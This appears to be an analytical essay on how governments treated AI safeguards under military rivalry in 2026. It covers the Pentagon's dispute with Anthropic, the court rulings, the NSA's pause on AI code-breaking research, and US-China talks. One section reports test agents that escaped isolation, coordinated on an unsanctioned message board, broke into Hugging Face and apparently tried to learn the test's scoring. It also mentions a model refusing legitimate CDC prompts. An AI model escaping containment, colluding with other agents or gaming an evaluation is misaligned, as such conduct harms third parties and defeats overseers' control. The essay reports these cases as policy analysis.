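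*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) was prompted by a September 2026 call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. In its model, two equally advanced firms both pause when their AI is slightly more capable than current safety methods can handle, but both race when it is far more capable than that. A crisis that advanced capabilities while safety research stalled could push developers past the point where they would have paused.

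### What the models leave out

These models assume that teams act on calculation, but people in a crisis also panic. In the late 1950s the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning them out like sausages. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that when the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Their model treats this as a case of private information, which can explain why a country that thinks it is behind takes risks, but not why American analysts were wrong by so much. Fear may have contributed to the error, and a government that overestimates its rival will act as though its lead were smaller than it is.

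The models also treat secrecy narrowly. They account for whether teams know one another's capabilities, but not for whether a team can learn from another's accidents. In wartime, a laboratory that discovered a dangerous fault in its AI might have to hide it from everyone, including allies whose AI has the same fault. Science suffered greatly in the First World War when scientists could not read one another's work, and safety research would suffer in the same way.

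The models also leave out the people who do the safety work. They assume that a team can choose any level of safety if it is willing to go more slowly. In reality, precautions depend on a fairly small number of specialists, who might be drafted into weapons work, leave the country or resign. Several left OpenAI and other companies in 2024, in peacetime, because they thought commercial deadlines were taking priority. Suppose the race model is changed so that losing such people means full precautions work only 80% of the time. Every payoff shrinks in the same proportion, so the teams make the same choices as in the original model. But in the case where war cripples the rival and the original model predicts no risk, the chance of disaster is now 20%, almost as high as before the war.

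Haste can also make the remaining safety research less useful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much safety work tries to find out whether a system is too dangerous to develop further or deploy. Such findings help only if someone is willing to stop when a system is too dangerous, and a developer in a race is less likely to stop. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each level of AI capability before a stronger system arrives. Safety research could therefore do less to improve safety in wartime, even if the government funded more of it.

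## How governments have treated AI safeguards under military pressure

Race models predict that fear of a rival leads developers to cut precautions, but they cannot show whether real governments behave this way. The actions of American officials in 2026 provide some evidence. The defence department told its staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and it punished an AI company for keeping two limits on military use. Yet the National Security Agency (NSA), also part of the department, later asked companies to pause one kind of research because their AI models were getting too good at it.

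### A wartime approach before the war

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a strategy memorandum for putting AI into every part of the armed forces. In it, the Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race and tells staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

If "alignment" has its usual technical meaning here, Hegseth was accepting that some military systems will do things their users did not want. But the memorandum never defines the word. The sentence comes in a paragraph about how fast the department learns and adopts new tools, and elsewhere the memorandum uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for policies that agree with one another. He could have meant that staff should not wait for every office to agree. The technical meaning seems more likely in a document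 about AI models, but the sentence is too ambiguous to be strong evidence on its own.

Under other instructions, staff are to settle questions of risk "as if we were at war", and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The armed forces should receive the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and meeting this target becomes a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The department and its cloud providers test each new version of Anthropic's model, Claude, before approving it for operations, so the target leaves them less time to find faults.

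Three days later, Hegseth promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress" in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, according to Lopez's official account, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also redefined "responsible AI" to mean truthful systems that the department uses securely and lawfully. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's note for contractors, treats the speech and three memoranda of 9 January as a single agenda.

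The strategy came seven weeks before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, so that war cannot have caused it. It is better evidence that rivalry without war can lead a government to loosen its rules. Security was only part of the motive, though, because the passage that rejects suppliers' restrictions also bans models with "ideological 'tuning'", a complaint from domestic politics.

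### Two limits on the use of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the largely undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial model has three protections: Anthropic trains it to follow human intentions, runs software that looks for harmful activity, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. In the version for national security users, the software only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see.

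The dispute was about the usage policy. The department's version allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the department used the model. The limits had not worried the department before. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

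In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage lethal autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing laws had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February and threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Alternatively, he said, the department might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude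 without the limits. The court noted that the threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

The government never carried out the second threat, and according to Lawfare the administration had apparently dropped it by the day of the deadline. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The war with Iran began the next day. The order gave the department up to six months to replace Claude, so commanders were still using it to choose targets in Iran during the phase-out.

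The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and complained that the company had become hostile in the press. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here". The email makes it hard to believe that he considered Anthropic a saboteur.

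### How the courts weighed the war

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 8 April 2026, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and called the questions it raised novel and difficult. But they gave more weight to the government's need to choose its own AI suppliers "during an active military conflict". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later sided with Anthropic, recorded no disagreement.

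In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims under the other law. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that the designation had no reasonable basis. The department could still buy AI from other companies.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model might shut down and make a military operation fail. Henderson dissented, having called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

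Part of the disagreement is technical. The California court relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it. Changing Claude's behaviour means training a replacement, which the department tests before use. This is a good answer to the fear of sabotage, but it does not fully answer the D.C. Circuit's worry, because a model trained to refuse some requests could refuse an important one without anyone at Anthropic intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. A government is not necessarily careless to worry about such refusals, since an unexpected refusal is itself a safety problem for a soldier. The objection is much weaker against the two contractual limits, because they could not make the software stop.

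The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Michael has insisted that the company is still designated a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*).

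The department made its demand months before the war, and the deadline expired the day before the first strikes, so the war did not create the pressure on Anthropic. The war did make judges more reluctant to interfere, at least in April. This effect is narrower than Tomasik's argument implies, but it is important because courts are among the few bodies that can stop a government from removing safeguards.

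### Manhattan Project proposals and the Genesis Mission

Some officials wanted the state to go much further than buying commercial models. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI before China. A year later, Trump signed an executive order that created the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

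The Genesis Mission has a different goal from the commission's programme. It applies AI to science and does not commit the government to building AGI. The order told the Energy Department to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. The January strategy tells the armed forces to use the same platform.

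An executive order cannot appropriate money. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced the first large sum for the mission, a little over $320 million. That is less than 0.3% of what it would cost today to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of national output for a year. The comparison with the bomb shows how officials wanted people to see the mission, but it is weak evidence of how fast AI will develop.

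### The NSA asks for a pause

The clearest American act of restraint came from an intelligence agency. Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets with mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. In 2026, AI companies told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work.

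The public learned of the request in December, but the pauses had started earlier. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused their research. Google's stopped in November, and one of the two people said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied.

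The NSA is also considering longer-lasting rules, which might require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do, and give the agency a first look at any important finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said such decisions should be made by the government. The government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and ultimately failed, so it may find the new rules hard to impose on anyone who does not cooperate.

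This episode counts against the claim that danger always makes governments less careful. Officials saw a risk in frontier research and asked for a halt, and by most accounts the leading companies agreed despite competing with one another. But the officials also feared that China would steal the results. A first look at the results would give the NSA, America's main code-breaking agency, early knowledge of every weakness, which it could exploit as well as fix. To its credit, the NSA also warned the public and published guidance on replacing vulnerable encryption, sooner than the companies had expected.

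VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, in what resembles a secret system of regulation. The article does not identify the models or explain the decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials were preventing accidents, guarding secrets or favouring certain companies.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. The break-in is a useful comparison with war because no foreign enemy was involved.

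Almost all of the reaction favored tighter control. OpenAI called the attack a warning shot. The company was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when outside researchers began testing its monitoring system that summer, but by October it was monitoring every run for its most capable models. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. In early December, according to Reuters, the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also escaped from test environments.

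By then, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that harm third parties, as happened to Hugging Face.

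None of the three was law by early December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Trump and Hegseth imposed their bans on Anthropic within hours of each other, three days after the ultimatum. An executive can remove a safeguard, or punish a company for keeping one, much faster than a legislature can create one. In a short crisis, that difference in speed could matter more than what most officials believe about AI risk.

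### Beijing's rules and the talks with Washington

In October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, in AsiaOne (2026), reports that the commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one aim. Export controls limit who gets the technology but do not slow its development inside China, so they are more like a guard against theft, the NSA's concern, than a safety rule. China's 2023 regulations on generative AI do restrict domestic companies, but they apply to services for the public and exempt an organisation's internal research.

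There is far less public evidence about how the Chinese armed forces weigh speed against testing. No Chinese court has published anything like the record of the Anthropic dispute, and a Chinese supplier that objected to a military use would probably not say so in the press. This lack of evidence does not show whether China is more careful or more reckless than the United States.

The United States and China have at least discussed restraint. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in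 military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this.

An unwritten agreement is weak evidence of restraint, because neither side can check whether the other is keeping it. Still, if Bessent's account is right, the administration agreed with Xi on a limit close to one it had refused to accept from Anthropic. Hegseth had accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The dispute with Anthropic therefore seems to have been as much about who sets the limits as about whether limits should exist.

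### Does the source of a crisis matter?

In 2013 Rob Bensinger suggested that survivors of a disaster would be more alert to extreme risks if AI had caused it. The events of 2026 give him some support, since controlling AI was the obvious remedy after AI agents attacked a company, while officials thinking about a foreign rival saw a limit on AI as a handicap.

The encryption alarm does not fit this division well, since it involved both a dangerous AI capability and a foreign rival. Whether a safeguard would hinder the government may better predict how the government treats it. The Department of War expected to use Claude, so it saw Anthropic's limits as an obstacle. It gained nothing from AI companies publishing ways to break encryption, which could expose its many secrets. The American government acted similarly in the Second World War, when it paid for radar research but kept many radar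 patents secret. Civilian regulation often follows the same division. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes systems that are only for military, defence or national security purposes.

These few episodes come from one year, and most took place under one administration that was unusually hostile to one of the companies involved. They also show only how officials reacted to existing systems during a regional war. A government that believed its survival depended on AI might care less about unreliable models or about secrets.

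These cases suggest that military adoption and frontier research can move in opposite directions. The January strategy speeds up adoption by getting finished models to soldiers sooner. It relies on private companies to build those models and cites the hundreds of billions of dollars that investors are putting into American AI. Removing a limit on how officers use Claude does not shorten the time Anthropic needs to train its next model. The NSA's request directly slowed research, but only in one field.

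Pressure on suppliers could still affect the laboratories. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and other developers may conclude that they cannot afford similar limits. But the April order in the D.C. Circuit mentions that Claude became more popular with the public after Anthropic's refusal. A company with enough civilian customers can refuse a military contract and survive. It would have much less choice if a president invoked the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened before the war started.
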